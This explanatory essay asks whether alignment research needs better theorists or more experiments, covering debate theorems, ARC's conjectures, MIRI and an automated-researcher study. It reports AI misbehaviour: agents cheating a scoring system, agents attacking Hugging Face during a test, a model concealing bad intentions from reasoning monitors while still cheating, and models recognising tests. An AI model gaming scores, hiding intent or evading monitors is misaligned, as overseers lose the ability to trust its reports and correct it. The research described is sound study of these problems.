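The anonymous critic replied that these theories succeeded only because scientists later compared them with experiments, corrected their flaws and discarded the mistaken ones. The critic also thinks aysja confused philosophy with mathematics. Philosophical thinking about what we observe is necessary, but mathematical precision can make a theory look more reliable than it is.

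Despite the rejoinder, Altair could reasonably say that he is at the stage Einstein was at when he thought about trains and did not need to run experiments. But Einstein was trying to reconcile well-tested theories of light and motion, which ruled out most of what he might otherwise have imagined. His conclusions were also tested further before anyone's life depended on them. If a theory of agents can only be properly tested on a system too dangerous to build, a mistake in it could go unnoticed until it was too late to correct. This is a good reason to prefer theories that also make predictions about today's systems, even if the theorist has no use for experiments yet.

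### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

*Logical Induction* has five authors, all of whom worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded under a different name in 2000. In the mid-2010s, when few other people worked on AI safety, MIRI treated alignment largely as a mathematics problem. As Garrabrant and colleagues explain it, real AI systems will use approximations and rules of thumb, but engineers will find it easier to make these systems reliable if they know what ideal they are approximating. Existing theories could not supply that ideal, because formal logic deals badly with systems that reason about themselves, and probability theory deals badly with unproved statements.

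MIRI and its collaborators proved several theorems along these lines. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and two colleagues showed how a system could consistently assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, provided it allowed for tiny errors. Sawin and Demski proved their result on conflicting properties the same year. Another group proved that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other. Logical induction followed in 2016. Most of these results concern idealised reasoners, partly because realistic ones are much harder to analyse mathematically. None has become a standard tool for making deployed AI systems safer.

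From 2017 MIRI put much of its effort into other research, most of it unpublished. In 2020 it said that this work had largely failed. In January 2024 it announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It parted with its agent foundations team later that year.

The leaders of agent foundations have mainly blamed a shortage of time. Yudkowsky has said that powerful AI will arrive too soon for the field to make much difference, which fits Soares's view that conceptual work is serial. But both men have also blamed a lack of ability. They have argued that people should find ways to make some people smarter before trying to align superintelligence.

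The explanations based on time and ability overlap, because abler researchers might need fewer years to find the right definitions. A third explanation is that some of the problems are ill-posed. If no single definition of "agent" fits all the things people call agents, no researcher can find one, although an abler researcher might recognise this sooner.

MIRI's record offers one useful comparison, between a success and a failure by the same small group. Logical uncertainty had been a recognised problem for over sixty years, and philosophers had already suggested weakening the rules of probability. The group then found a criterion with most of the properties researchers in the field wanted. The problem was well-posed, though it may not have looked so for decades. Finding the criterion presumably took the right people, as well as ideas from computer science that did not exist in 1950. The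 group also wanted a theory of logical counterfactuals but did not find one. Its ability was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from something else, such as the difficulty of the problem, the available theory or luck. One success and one failure are too few to show which.

The AI systems of 2026 may provide better evidence. They can prove many precisely stated theorems cheaply, and agent foundations researchers can use them. If the field's main questions remain open anyway, a shortage of people who can prove theorems probably did not hold it back.

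## Which alignment questions are settled by proof and which by experiment

Agent foundations is a small part of alignment research. Some alignment researchers have exact statements to prove, and many more train AI models and measure what happens. The table sorts their work by what would settle its questions. Nobody has measured which inputs are scarce, so the third column is a judgement.

| Question | What counts as an answer | Scarce input | Example |
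|---|---|---|---|
| Does a guarantee follow from these assumptions? | A proof or a counterexample | Theorists, and assumptions that fit real systems | AI debate, the learning-theoretic agenda, the no-coincidence conjecture |
| How does this model behave, and what changes it? | A result that holds up on new tests | Models, computing power, time for runs, good tests | Interpretability, evaluations, training interventions |
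| Does a quantity from a theorem reveal anything about real networks? | A theorem, and measurements that agree with it | Computing power, and people who know both sides | Singular learning theory |
| What is an agent? | No agreed standard | Definitions | Agent foundations |
| Will a safety plan work on systems nobody has built? | An argument that convinces experts | Reliable ways to judge such arguments | Threat models, safety cases |

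### A theorem about AI debate

Developers train AI systems partly by having people judge their answers, which works badly when people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems debate the answer in front of a human judge. One debater breaks its argument into smaller claims and the other picks a claim to attack. They repeat this until they reach a question the judge can answer. For example, a dispute over thousands of lines of code might end at the question of which version of a software library a company uses.

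Experiments later exposed a weakness in debate, the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into pieces that neither side can check. Suppose x is the product of two enormous primes, and the dishonest debater claims that x is prime. Both debaters can quickly tell that this is false without knowing the factors, as Lucas could with 2^67 − 1. The dishonest debater then divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of x. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which, and will probably attack a true one.

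*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. A *prover* splits the argument into subclaims, and an *estimator* gives a probability to each combination of true and false subclaims. The prover then chooses a subclaim to examine further and bets that its probability is too high or too low. The prover scores points if the estimator's next set of probabilities, or a human judgement in the last round, shows an error in that direction, and a larger error earns proportionally more points.

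In the prime example, the estimator can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Each claim then has a 90% probability of being true, but the probability that all ten are true is zero, so the estimator never has to accept that x is prime. A prover that doesn't know where the factor is can't tell which of the 90% estimates is too high.

The theorem assumes that checkable evidence exists whether the right answer is yes or no, and that the argument splits into subclaims, and eventually into questions that people judge correctly. It also assumes that an honest prover can answer every subclaim itself and that its argument is stable. Stable means that, for some number ρ, if each subclaim has probability at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has probability at most ρε of changing.

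For example, suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works. About 50 of the 200, or a quarter, would have to be wrong to eliminate the majority, so ρ is 4. An argument with 100 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 100. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong and no two are ever wrong at once, the conclusion is certain to fail.

Let d be the number of levels of subclaims and P the share of questions the prover answers correctly. Under these assumptions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two bounds:

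- honest prover's expected score ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1), on nearly every question and against any estimator
- any prover's average score ≤ P/ρ^(d+1) + η, against a suitable estimator

The suitable estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover, and more computation can make the margin η as small as one likes. A prover that is right 60% of the time can therefore score little more than 60% of what an honest prover is guaranteed, so training for a high score should favour correct answers. The second bound holds even if the prover's argument is unstable or nobody can check its subclaims. The drawback is that a correct argument also loses if it is unstable.

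The guarantee takes much more computation for deep arguments. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the honest prover is guaranteed only 1/4^4, or 1/256. The margin η has to be much smaller than that to be useful, and the bound on the estimator's work grows as 1/η². Setting η to a tenth of 1/256 contributes a factor of about 6.6 million to that bound.

An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability with conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one subclaim given others. Three of the co-authors found the mistake without an experiment and corrected it by using each subclaim's overall probability. But only experiments can show whether human judges answer the final questions correctly, whether real disputes have stable arguments, and whether training leads AI systems to play the game as the theorem assumes.

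### The no-coincidence conjecture

Nobody has proved that every digit occurs equally often in π. But if 3 made up 11% of the digits instead of 10%, most mathematicians would expect there to be a reason. Timothy Gowers calls this the no-coincidence principle. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on alignment theory, hopes the principle also covers neural networks. A trained network predicts far better than one with random weights, so something in its structure ought to explain why.

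The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this hope into an exact conjecture about reversible circuits. Such a circuit changes one string of 3n bits into another in a way that can always be undone. A circuit is *special* if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

A circuit is extremely unlikely to be special by chance. If n is 10, about a million inputs (2^20) end in ten zeros, and a random output does so one time in 1,024. About 1,000 of those inputs should therefore have outputs that also end in ten zeros, and the chance that none do is roughly e^(−1024), or 1 in 10^445. But some circuits are special for a simple reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

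The conjecture is that every special circuit has some such reason, and that a computer can check it. More precisely, there is a program V that takes a circuit and a piece of advice, and runs in time polynomial in the circuit's size. For every special circuit, some reasonably short advice makes V accept, while for 99% of random circuits no advice does.

The advice serves as an explanation, which is weaker than a proof because V may accept some circuits that are not special. If 99% were replaced by 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false. NP = coNP says roughly that if every "yes" answer to a type of question has a short proof, so does every "no" answer.

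ARC suspects that its conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit is special by luck. Researchers might still find a verification algorithm V that seems to work. So even a precisely stated question may never get a proof, and the most likely conclusive answer to this one is a refutation, which ARC says might lead it to change direction. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, with one plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself.

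*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) brings the idea closer to real AI systems. It proves that wide networks with random weights have nearly independent outputs exactly when the function each unit applies averages zero over normally distributed inputs. The popular ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, averages about 0.4, so it meets this condition only after that average is subtracted. When outputs are nearly independent, a surprising pattern is unlikely to arise by chance, which makes these networks a promising setting for the conjecture.

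The Alignment Research Center wants explanations of neural networks that an algorithm can use, even if no person could understand them. *Competing with sampling*, a paper from the center, contrasts this with most research on networks' internals, which aims for partial human understanding. Such explanations could help estimate how often a model does something catastrophic. If it does so on one input in a billion, a million random tests have a 99.9% chance of finding no instance.

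*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), shows how to estimate the average output of wide random networks without running them, and more accurately than by sampling. ARC has yet to extend this method to trained networks, which are the ones that matter for safety. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, writes that networks very likely have heuristic explanations, but he puts the chance that finding them is practical at less than 50%. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* estimates that between one and ten people work full-time on the agenda.

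### The learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda seeks mathematical guarantees about systems that learn from experience. Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* explains the motivation, which is that anyone can discuss what it means for an AI system to have goals, but the question is intractable while it is so imprecise.

Learning theorists often measure performance by *regret*, the difference between what a system achieved and what the best strategy would have. Suppose a system must follow one of ten advisers each day, and a bad choice loses it at most one point. A standard theorem gives a method whose expected total loss after T days exceeds the best adviser's by at most √(T ln 10 / 2), whatever happens. After 10,000 days, the bound is about 107 points, or roughly one point every three months.

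This guarantee assumes that the system can learn from its mistakes. An AI system may not get that chance after an irreversible action, and no method is guaranteed to avoid unknown traps of this kind by trial and error alone. Kosoy has studied systems that can defer some decisions to an adviser who knows how to avoid traps, which makes guarantees possible again. As with debate, mathematics can settle whether the guarantee follows, but not whether human advisers are that reliable.

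### Anthropic's automated researchers

Most alignment research is about how particular models behave. Interpretability researchers look for the computations that produce a network's behaviour, which is the field's aim as stated in *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* (2025). Evaluators put models in test situations and record what they do. Other researchers change how a model is trained and see whether its behaviour improves. All three groups need models and computing power, because nobody can yet predict a large network's behaviour from its weights.

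In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that automated the last kind of work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave the task to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. They chose ten failures that public tests could already measure:

- sycophancy
- jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's training)
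- prompt injection (instructions hidden in the data a model reads)
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how success is measured)
- concealing uncertainty

Five agents worked in parallel on one failure at a time. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. If a monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program scored the result, and the agent started again, repeating this cycle for up to 48 hours. The agents could not use answers from stronger models or data from the tests.

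A method's score on each test was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, a method that raised the model's result from 60% to 80% would score 0.5. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of the scores across three to five tests, which rewards balanced progress. Scores of 0.8 and 0.2 give a geometric mean of 0.4, and a method that brings no improvement on one test gets zero overall. The researchers also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

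For all ten failures, the leading method improved on the original model in another test the agents never saw. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They improved almost all results in audits by Petri, a tool that runs a model through simulated conversations designed to elicit bad behaviour. Training against a single test did not generalise this way.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas. All had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For three of the failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's abilities.

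The researchers acknowledge that this comparison was unfair. The humans never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them, whereas the automated figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and includes some luck. Human specialists at leading companies might also have had better ideas. The result therefore reflects the effect of feedback as much as the difference between people and AI. In a further test, 30 automated runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 that chose their own direction.

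The researchers found that agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the final methods came from cheating, but the monitors might have missed subtler cases.

In an early follow-up, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples. The trained model scored 65% in a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for this audit, so 65% may overstate how much the model improved in general. The experiment did not test whether any improvement would survive extensive further training.

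The main result depended on fast experiments. At half an hour each, 150 attempts need about 75 hours of GPU time. The researchers expect some failures to appear only when models work on a task for days. If each attempt took three days, five agents would need three months to make 150, however good their ideas were.

### Singular learning theory

In some research, a theorem defines a quantity that people then have to measure. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, studies models such as neural networks, in which many different settings of the weights give the same behaviour.

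The main quantity is the *learning coefficient*, λ, which describes how quickly good weight settings become rare as the permitted error shrinks. For example, if a model has one weight, w, and its error is w², keeping the error below 0.0001 requires w to lie between −0.01 and 0.01. If the error is w⁴ instead, w can lie anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, a range ten times as wide. The width of the range is proportional to the square root of the permitted error in the first case, so λ is 1/2, and to its fourth root in the second, so λ is 1/4. A solution with a lower λ is simpler in the sense that its weights can be less precise.

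Watanabe proved that an ideal statistical learner with n examples favours the solution with the lowest value of approximately

nL + λ ln n

where L is the average error per example. Suppose one solution has L = 0.10 and λ = 10, and another has L = 0.09 and λ = 50. With 10,000 examples, the totals are about 1,092 and 1,361, so the learner prefers the simpler solution. With 100,000 examples, they are about 10,115 and 9,576, and the more accurate one wins. The learner can therefore switch abruptly from one way of solving a task to another as it gets more data.

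Such switches matter for safety because two solutions that work equally well in training may behave differently elsewhere. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that alignment requires understanding how training data shapes a model's structure, which develops gradually from an unorganised start. Researchers can't calculate λ exactly for a large network, so they estimate it by sampling weights close to the trained ones and measuring how much the error rises. Watanabe's theorem is about an ideal learner with a lot of data, while developers train real networks by small successive adjustments, so researchers need experiments to find out whether λ is informative about real networks.

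### Carlsmith's distinction

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith classifies alignment research by how people can evaluate it. Work that improves a number, such as a model's rate of sycophancy, is the easiest to evaluate. What he calls normal science is harder. Researchers have to interpret experiments, but new data can show that an interpretation is wrong. He counts mathematics as normal science because people have reliable ways to check it. He also regards much of alignment research as normal science, and calls that part *empirical alignment research*.

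*Conceptual alignment research* covers questions that neither experiments nor formal methods can settle by the time people need an answer. Examples include how a future system might escape control and whether an overall safety plan is sound. People can evaluate this work only by thinking and arguing about it, as they do in philosophy, and their record of reaching agreement that way is poor. The category depends on how people can check the work, not on how much conceptual skill it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it wouldn't count, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

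If people can't judge research directly, they can study the process that produced it. For example, researchers could train an AI system on easy physics problems and test whether it also does well on medium ones. The result would be evidence about how far to trust the system on problems too hard for people to check. Researchers could also test whether debate helps people judge work they don't understand. They could withhold recent string theory results from a model, then ask physicists from other fields to rediscover them with its help. Carlsmith therefore hopes to automate empirical research first and use it to make conceptual research easier to evaluate.

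One comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research* objects that normal science depends on conceptual work more than this suggests. The commenter had found very different figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemicals. The commenter thinks one of the measurements rested on a false assumption, which more measurements of the same kind would not have revealed. Someone who trusted only data might have concluded instead that biology is messy. If the objection is right, a large automated programme of alignment experiments could make the same kind of mistake many times.

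*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that automated alignment research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no system is trying to sabotage it. Developers would then be confident that a new model was safe when it wasn't. Anthropic largely avoided this danger in its experiment by choosing failures that existing tests could measure.

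### Is this model deceiving its overseers?

Some questions need a definition, a proof and a measurement. To find out whether a model is deceiving its overseers, researchers first have to decide what counts as deception. Anthropic's experiment defined it narrowly, as stating under pressure something the model privately knows to be false. Researchers testing for this have to establish what the model believes, for instance by asking a neutral question, and then check whether pressure changes its answer. A model that gave the same false answer both times would appear to be mistaken rather than lying. The definition leaves out a model that says nothing false but hides a plan, or behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching.

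Once researchers have chosen a definition, they can prove what a given kind of evidence would establish. Suppose a model passes 10,000 independent tests without deceiving anyone. If the tests are a random sample of the situations it will face, we can be 95% confident that it deceives in fewer than about 3 situations in 10,000. At that rate, a model that handles a billion requests could still deceive people 300,000 times. The calculation fails if the model can recognise a test and behaves differently in one. Theorems about debate can also establish whether a set of rules would reward a false argument.

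Researchers have to measure how often a real model deceives people, whether it behaves differently when it seems to detect that it is being tested, and whether its internal activity reveals when it is lying. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan that would combine proof and measurement. An algorithm would flag deception from a model's internal workings and estimate how often that deception would lead to catastrophe, and developers would train the model until the estimate was acceptably low.

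### How much present models can teach

People who expect measurement to be decisive can point out that questions about deceptive AI were once purely theoretical and can now be studied by experiment. Carlsmith thinks alignment researchers have unusually good conditions for experiments, since they can inspect every part of a model, repeat a test thousands of times and often work with little computing power. He expects building a safe superintelligence to take a lot of conceptual research, but he is cautiously optimistic that people can first build AI systems that do alignment research as well as the best humans, mainly by doing more of the empirical work they already do.

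Christiano also thinks that present models resemble future dangerous ones in important ways. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. In *Returning to ARC*, he argues that a model that does this to get a reward is not conceptually different from one that would try to take over the US government. But he draws the opposite lesson for research, which is that researchers should start looking for new methods now. If they already know what the failure looks like, he argues, a worse example is unlikely to give them new ideas for preventing it. He puts the chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20–30%.

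The main reason to doubt experiments on present models is that more capable models could be better at hiding deception. Carlsmith's examples of empirical research include a finding by Baker and colleagues (2025) that a model trained not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning stopped expressing them but went on cheating. A test that relied on the written reasoning would have shown an improvement. Christiano expects methods that rely on human supervision to fail once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out.

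One commenter on *Returning to ARC* argues that existing methods don't even align existing models. The commenter believes that different companies' models had similar rates of recent security incidents, although the companies had invested very different amounts in alignment. Christiano replied that by "break down" he meant that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. He thinks developers could push existing methods much further than they have.

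Anthropic's results support the optimists only over a short range. The model that was 4.7 times as large as a small one was still small itself, and Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were close in ability (156 and 158 on an index by the research group Epoch AI). Developers could check whether the same methods keep working over several generations of models, but a good record could mean either that newer models are more honest or that they are better at recognising tests.

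Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking auditors to find it, as Marks and colleagues did in 2025. Because the researchers know the objective, they can test whether the auditors' methods work without taking the model's good behaviour at face value. However, an objective planted in a present-day model may be easier to find than one that a much more capable model developed by itself.

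## Whether more able researchers would speed up alignment research

If a shortage of ability holds alignment research back, the quickest remedy is to hire the most able people alive. *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money* (Colbourn, 2023) suggested paying Terence Tao about $5 million to work on alignment for a year. The same offer, which would pay for their time regardless of what they found, might go to any Fields medallist or to anyone a panel of leading alignment researchers would want on its ideal team.

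Colbourn argued that a lone genius is more likely to solve alignment than to solve climate change. Even after someone invents a better source of energy, people have to build it all over the world. A solution to alignment might need only a small group to accept a proof and one company to apply it. His argument assumes that alignment resembles the Poincaré conjecture, which his critics dispute.

Colbourn privately asked several organisations to take up the plan, and none did. By the time he published it in March 2023, he had come to think a worldwide moratorium on advanced AI was more urgent.

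### Whether leading mathematicians would come

Eliezer Yudkowsky said that MIRI would "absolutely pay" Tao if he wanted to work on alignment, but every adviser told Yudkowsky that you can't pay people at Tao's level to work on problems that don't interest them. In 2022 P., a user of LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate takes place, decided to try asking. P. posted a draft of an email to Tao and invited objections. One reader thought sending it would do mild harm, because it read like an order passed down from important people and ignored the curiosity that leads mathematicians to their problems.

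Another reader doubted the advisers' rule, citing Abhinav Kumar, who helped solve the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions and then left a post at MIT for a hedge fund, and four Fields medallists recruited by Huawei. Colbourn notes that the four medallists kept working close to their earlier research, so their example shows that a company can hire such people but doesn't show that they will change subject for money.

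Scott Aaronson, a leading theorist of computation, did move into alignment. He had said he would need an attractive technical problem to do so, but a serious offer from OpenAI seems to have been enough, and in 2022 he agreed to work on alignment there for a year. In 2025 he and John Dunbar proved the theorem about wide random networks that bears on ARC's no-coincidence conjecture. This is one clear case of an outside theorist contributing to alignment, on a question that others had already made precise.

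### Whether they have the right talent

Yudkowsky mainly objected to hiring "legible geniuses", people whose achievements outsiders can easily recognise. Such people tend to come from fields where people can quickly tell whether a result is good. He argued that they might do less well without that feedback and probably wouldn't know where the real difficulties of alignment lie, and that the funders couldn't judge their work.

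A mathematician who blogs as alkjash is trying to recruit colleagues to AI safety, but their description of mathematics supports Yudkowsky. Alkjash did much of their best work alone, without needing slow and noisy feedback from other people. Mathematicians can work like this because they can check a proof themselves, but nobody can check a definition of "agent" in the same way.

Other sceptics thought that alignment requires a skill closer to forecasting, because researchers have to predict how systems unlike any existing ones will behave. They suggested that a talent for predicting politics might be a better sign of promise than a Fields Medal. Defenders of the proposals replied that forecasters mostly combine data and expert opinion, while great mathematicians invent whole subjects. They added that Tao also models messy real phenomena, such as how a boat can sail faster than the wind. Nobody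 had tested whether either skill predicts success in alignment, so both sides were relying on impressions.

They also disagreed about who should judge a newcomer. One side wanted a paid trial, after which alignment researchers would decide whether the person had promise. The other found it laughable that a field with no agreed approach might tell Tao he wasn't good enough. But if nobody can assess a trial, the funders can't know whether their $5 million was well spent.

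Alignment recruiters look for different backgrounds depending on the problem. According to MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, someone with great mathematical depth but no philosophy could be an acceptable fit to work with Abram Demski on agent foundations, but "might struggle" to see which assumptions and theorems are useful. In its notice on the same site, ARC simply asks for a strong background in mathematics. One would expect this difference if theorem-proving talent is scarce mainly for problems that somebody has already stated.

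### Tsimerman and the Mathematical AI Safety Institute

In July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto announced at a press conference that he was going to OpenAI to work on AI safety. He had just received the Fields Medal for his part in proving the André–Oort conjecture, a central problem in modern number theory. One machine-learning professor, quoted in BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*, compared the move to "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager."

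Safety work may not waste Tsimerman's talent, although the joke assumes it would. He is known partly for connecting distant subjects, and that ability may transfer better than technical skill in one of them. He used o-minimality, a concept from mathematical logic, to make progress on questions in algebraic geometry, according to Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026).

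Tsimerman says that in current safety practice, developers ask a model to be good, check whether it is, and more or less leave it at that if it behaves for long enough. He would like stricter tests in controlled settings, where a model cannot carry out certain operations until some other condition is met. He admits this is much easier said than done.

Globes' *כוכב המתמטיקה שחושש מבינה מלאכותית אך הצטרף ל־OpenAI* (2026) lists the questions Tsimerman wants to answer: how people can understand what AI systems are doing, how the systems can be made to get along with one another and with us, and how anyone can prove that they aren't secretly plotting. Only the last question requires a proof, and someone would first have to define plotting. In *AI Safety and Mathematics*, an abstract for a talk, Tsimerman claims only that mathematics "might play a big role".

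In September Tsimerman and Andrew Critch, of the University of California, Berkeley, founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI). Reports differ on whether Tsimerman took the OpenAI job. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, writes that he took leave from Toronto to work at the company, while Jackson, in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, presents the institute as what he did instead. MAISI plans to work with OpenAI and other AI companies.

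The institute will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester, starting in January 2027. It has $10 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Even if the institute spent all of that on 30 visitors, each would cost about $330,000, a fifteenth of what Colbourn wanted to offer Tao.

Money therefore seems to have mattered less than Colbourn thought. In a New Scientist interview reported by Qubit, Tsimerman said he had waited for years to see whether AI would become as powerful as some researchers claimed. He then watched it solve problems he might have worked on himself. Yudkowsky's advisers may have been right that money couldn't interest such people, but AI's progress has since given them a reason to be interested.

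Fear for their jobs is also leading mathematicians to join AI companies. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a forum post by an academic mathematician, describes senior researchers leaving for the leading companies, some without having spent five minutes thinking about whether AI could kill everyone. The author thinks it would be much easier to talk many of them out of joining than to get them to do useful alignment work.

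### Problems written for mathematicians

Recruits need problems to work on. In the early 2010s MIRI tried to divide alignment into pieces that mathematicians would enjoy, and Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, is now trying something similar. In *Math for AI Safety*, a talk at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge, Levine (2024) used a problem from probability theory to show what language models could and couldn't do, and pointed to research that might help align future systems. In 2026 he began writing a survey paper to invite mathematicians into the field. While he was working on it, Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of open problems in eight research agendas. He released the collection publicly and called it very much a work in progress.

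Some readers of *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* doubted that alignment has many good problems. One thought many alignment problems were either ill-defined or too hard. In the theory of computation, for example, researchers can prove very little about programs in general, because programs are so varied. They make progress by choosing cases with enough structure. Researchers in agent foundations have often asked for theorems about arbitrary programs that reason about other programs. They would have to narrow such questions enough to make them tractable while keeping them relevant to AI. A working mathematician who had tried some of the problems agreed.

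This criticism suggests how to judge MAISI's first semester. The visitors could work on stated conjectures, such as ARC's, where specialists can check a proof, and on questions that still lack a definition. If they solved several of the conjectures but none of the undefined questions, theorem-proving talent would have been scarce in only part of the field. The institute should also give its stated problems to the best AI models. If a model can find the same proof for a few hundred dollars, we learn little from the result about the value of hiring professors.

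### Whether added researchers add up

Nate Soares argued in 2023 that even if the new recruits are good at alignment research, they might not speed it up, because alignment researchers don't "stack". If they did, a team four times as large would finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, each talented newcomer starts a new line of research that doesn't help anyone else's. For example, he could see no synergy between Yudkowsky's programme and Christiano's.

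But adding researchers can still improve the chance of success, even if it doesn't speed up work on any one idea. If ten people pursue independent ideas that each have a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). The gain is smaller if the ten share the same mistaken assumptions, as Trammell's hundred Einsteins do.

Soares's other argument is about serial time. He thinks someone has to withdraw for years to rethink a subject's concepts, as Grothendieck did in algebraic geometry. If alignment needs three such rounds, each with a new generation, he doubts the field can complete them in five years, however important it has become by then.

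Grothendieck's work was only partly solitary. During the 1960s Jean Dieudonné helped him write his new foundations, and a large seminar of students and colleagues developed them. Once he had a programme, other people could add to it. His case supports Soares's view that someone must find the right concepts, but it also suggests that the work of many researchers may begin to add up after that.

The value of abler researchers depends heavily on whether they can do the serial part of the work faster. In Soares's invented example, each of the four serial strands takes 25 years, however many people join. If an exceptional person could finish a strand in ten years, four such people and 90 ordinary researchers could do everything in ten years, with each of the 90 completing two of the 180 five-year pieces. Ability would then matter far more than the number of researchers. Nobody knows whether people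 that able exist, or whether thinking faster would help with a step that depends on waiting for a new generation.

The opposing view is that no single theory will solve alignment. Predicting how a proposed system of AI agents would behave in society may require machine learning, control theory, game theory, law, ethics and several competing theories of intelligence, and no one person knows all of these well enough. On this view, alignment research is more like building an aircraft than discovering relativity, so the field should recruit widely.

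The blogger alkjash agrees that AI safety isn't a single problem like the Riemann hypothesis. It includes deciding which values to give a system, keeping a system under control whatever its values, and monitoring computer chips to enforce a pause. In the Second World War, mathematicians worked on codes, ballistics and the atomic bomb. PIBBSS and Iliad, two groups that bring academics into alignment, run a residency together and call researchers with high academic standards "a crucial input" for turning alignment into a developed science. Alkjash and the two groups are all trying to recruit people, so they have an obvious reason to think more people would help.

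These views concern different kinds of work, so they conflict less than they seem to. People can divide up the work of monitoring chips or testing models, but probably not the work of inventing a concept. The disagreement is about how much progress depends on new concepts.

Able newcomers can also make matters worse. A commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* points out that someone who joins an AI company to work on safety may help to build dangerous systems sooner, whereas a mathematician can hardly damage an unsolved problem. Another commenter thinks that the people with the best strategic judgement joined the field early, so average judgement falls as the field grows. An organisation could avoid this by letting a few people with good judgement direct the rest, but even the early members disagree about who those people are. Colbourn himself saw a significant risk that his fellows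 would end up making AI more capable.

Growth also puts more pressure on readers. MAISI intends to bypass academic peer review and publish new ideas as quickly as possible, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. This shortens the wait between steps but leaves more of the checking to other researchers, and few people know this material. ARC has only eight employees. According to Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, one of them, the physicist Mike Winer, filled a whiteboard with equations for visiting mathematicians from Berkeley and asked whether any of it made sense. They looked at him in silence, and he had to go back and explain the background, as Thurston did in 1980.

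MAISI's visitors could also provide some evidence on stacking. If most of them join ARC's agenda or Vanessa Kosoy's and those agendas start producing results faster, Soares will have been too pessimistic. He will look right if the thirty mathematicians each start a new agenda instead.

### Whether AI can supply the ability

AI could make the argument about recruitment irrelevant by supplying the research ability itself. After the results of 2026, few people could compete with AI at settling conjectures that have already been stated.

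Agent foundations researchers have found AI much less helpful. In a forum discussion that began in March 2026, one of two close collaborators said they tried to delegate something to a language model at least once a day. It was good at finding known facts relevant to their work, and occasionally combined a few of them into a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. When they needed something new, it nearly always strung together relevant-sounding words that made no sense. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had recently begun to speed up their coding dramatically. The collaborators found that the stronger models released that summer were better at what earlier models already did fairly well, but had not yet decided how useful the new models were for new theoretical work.

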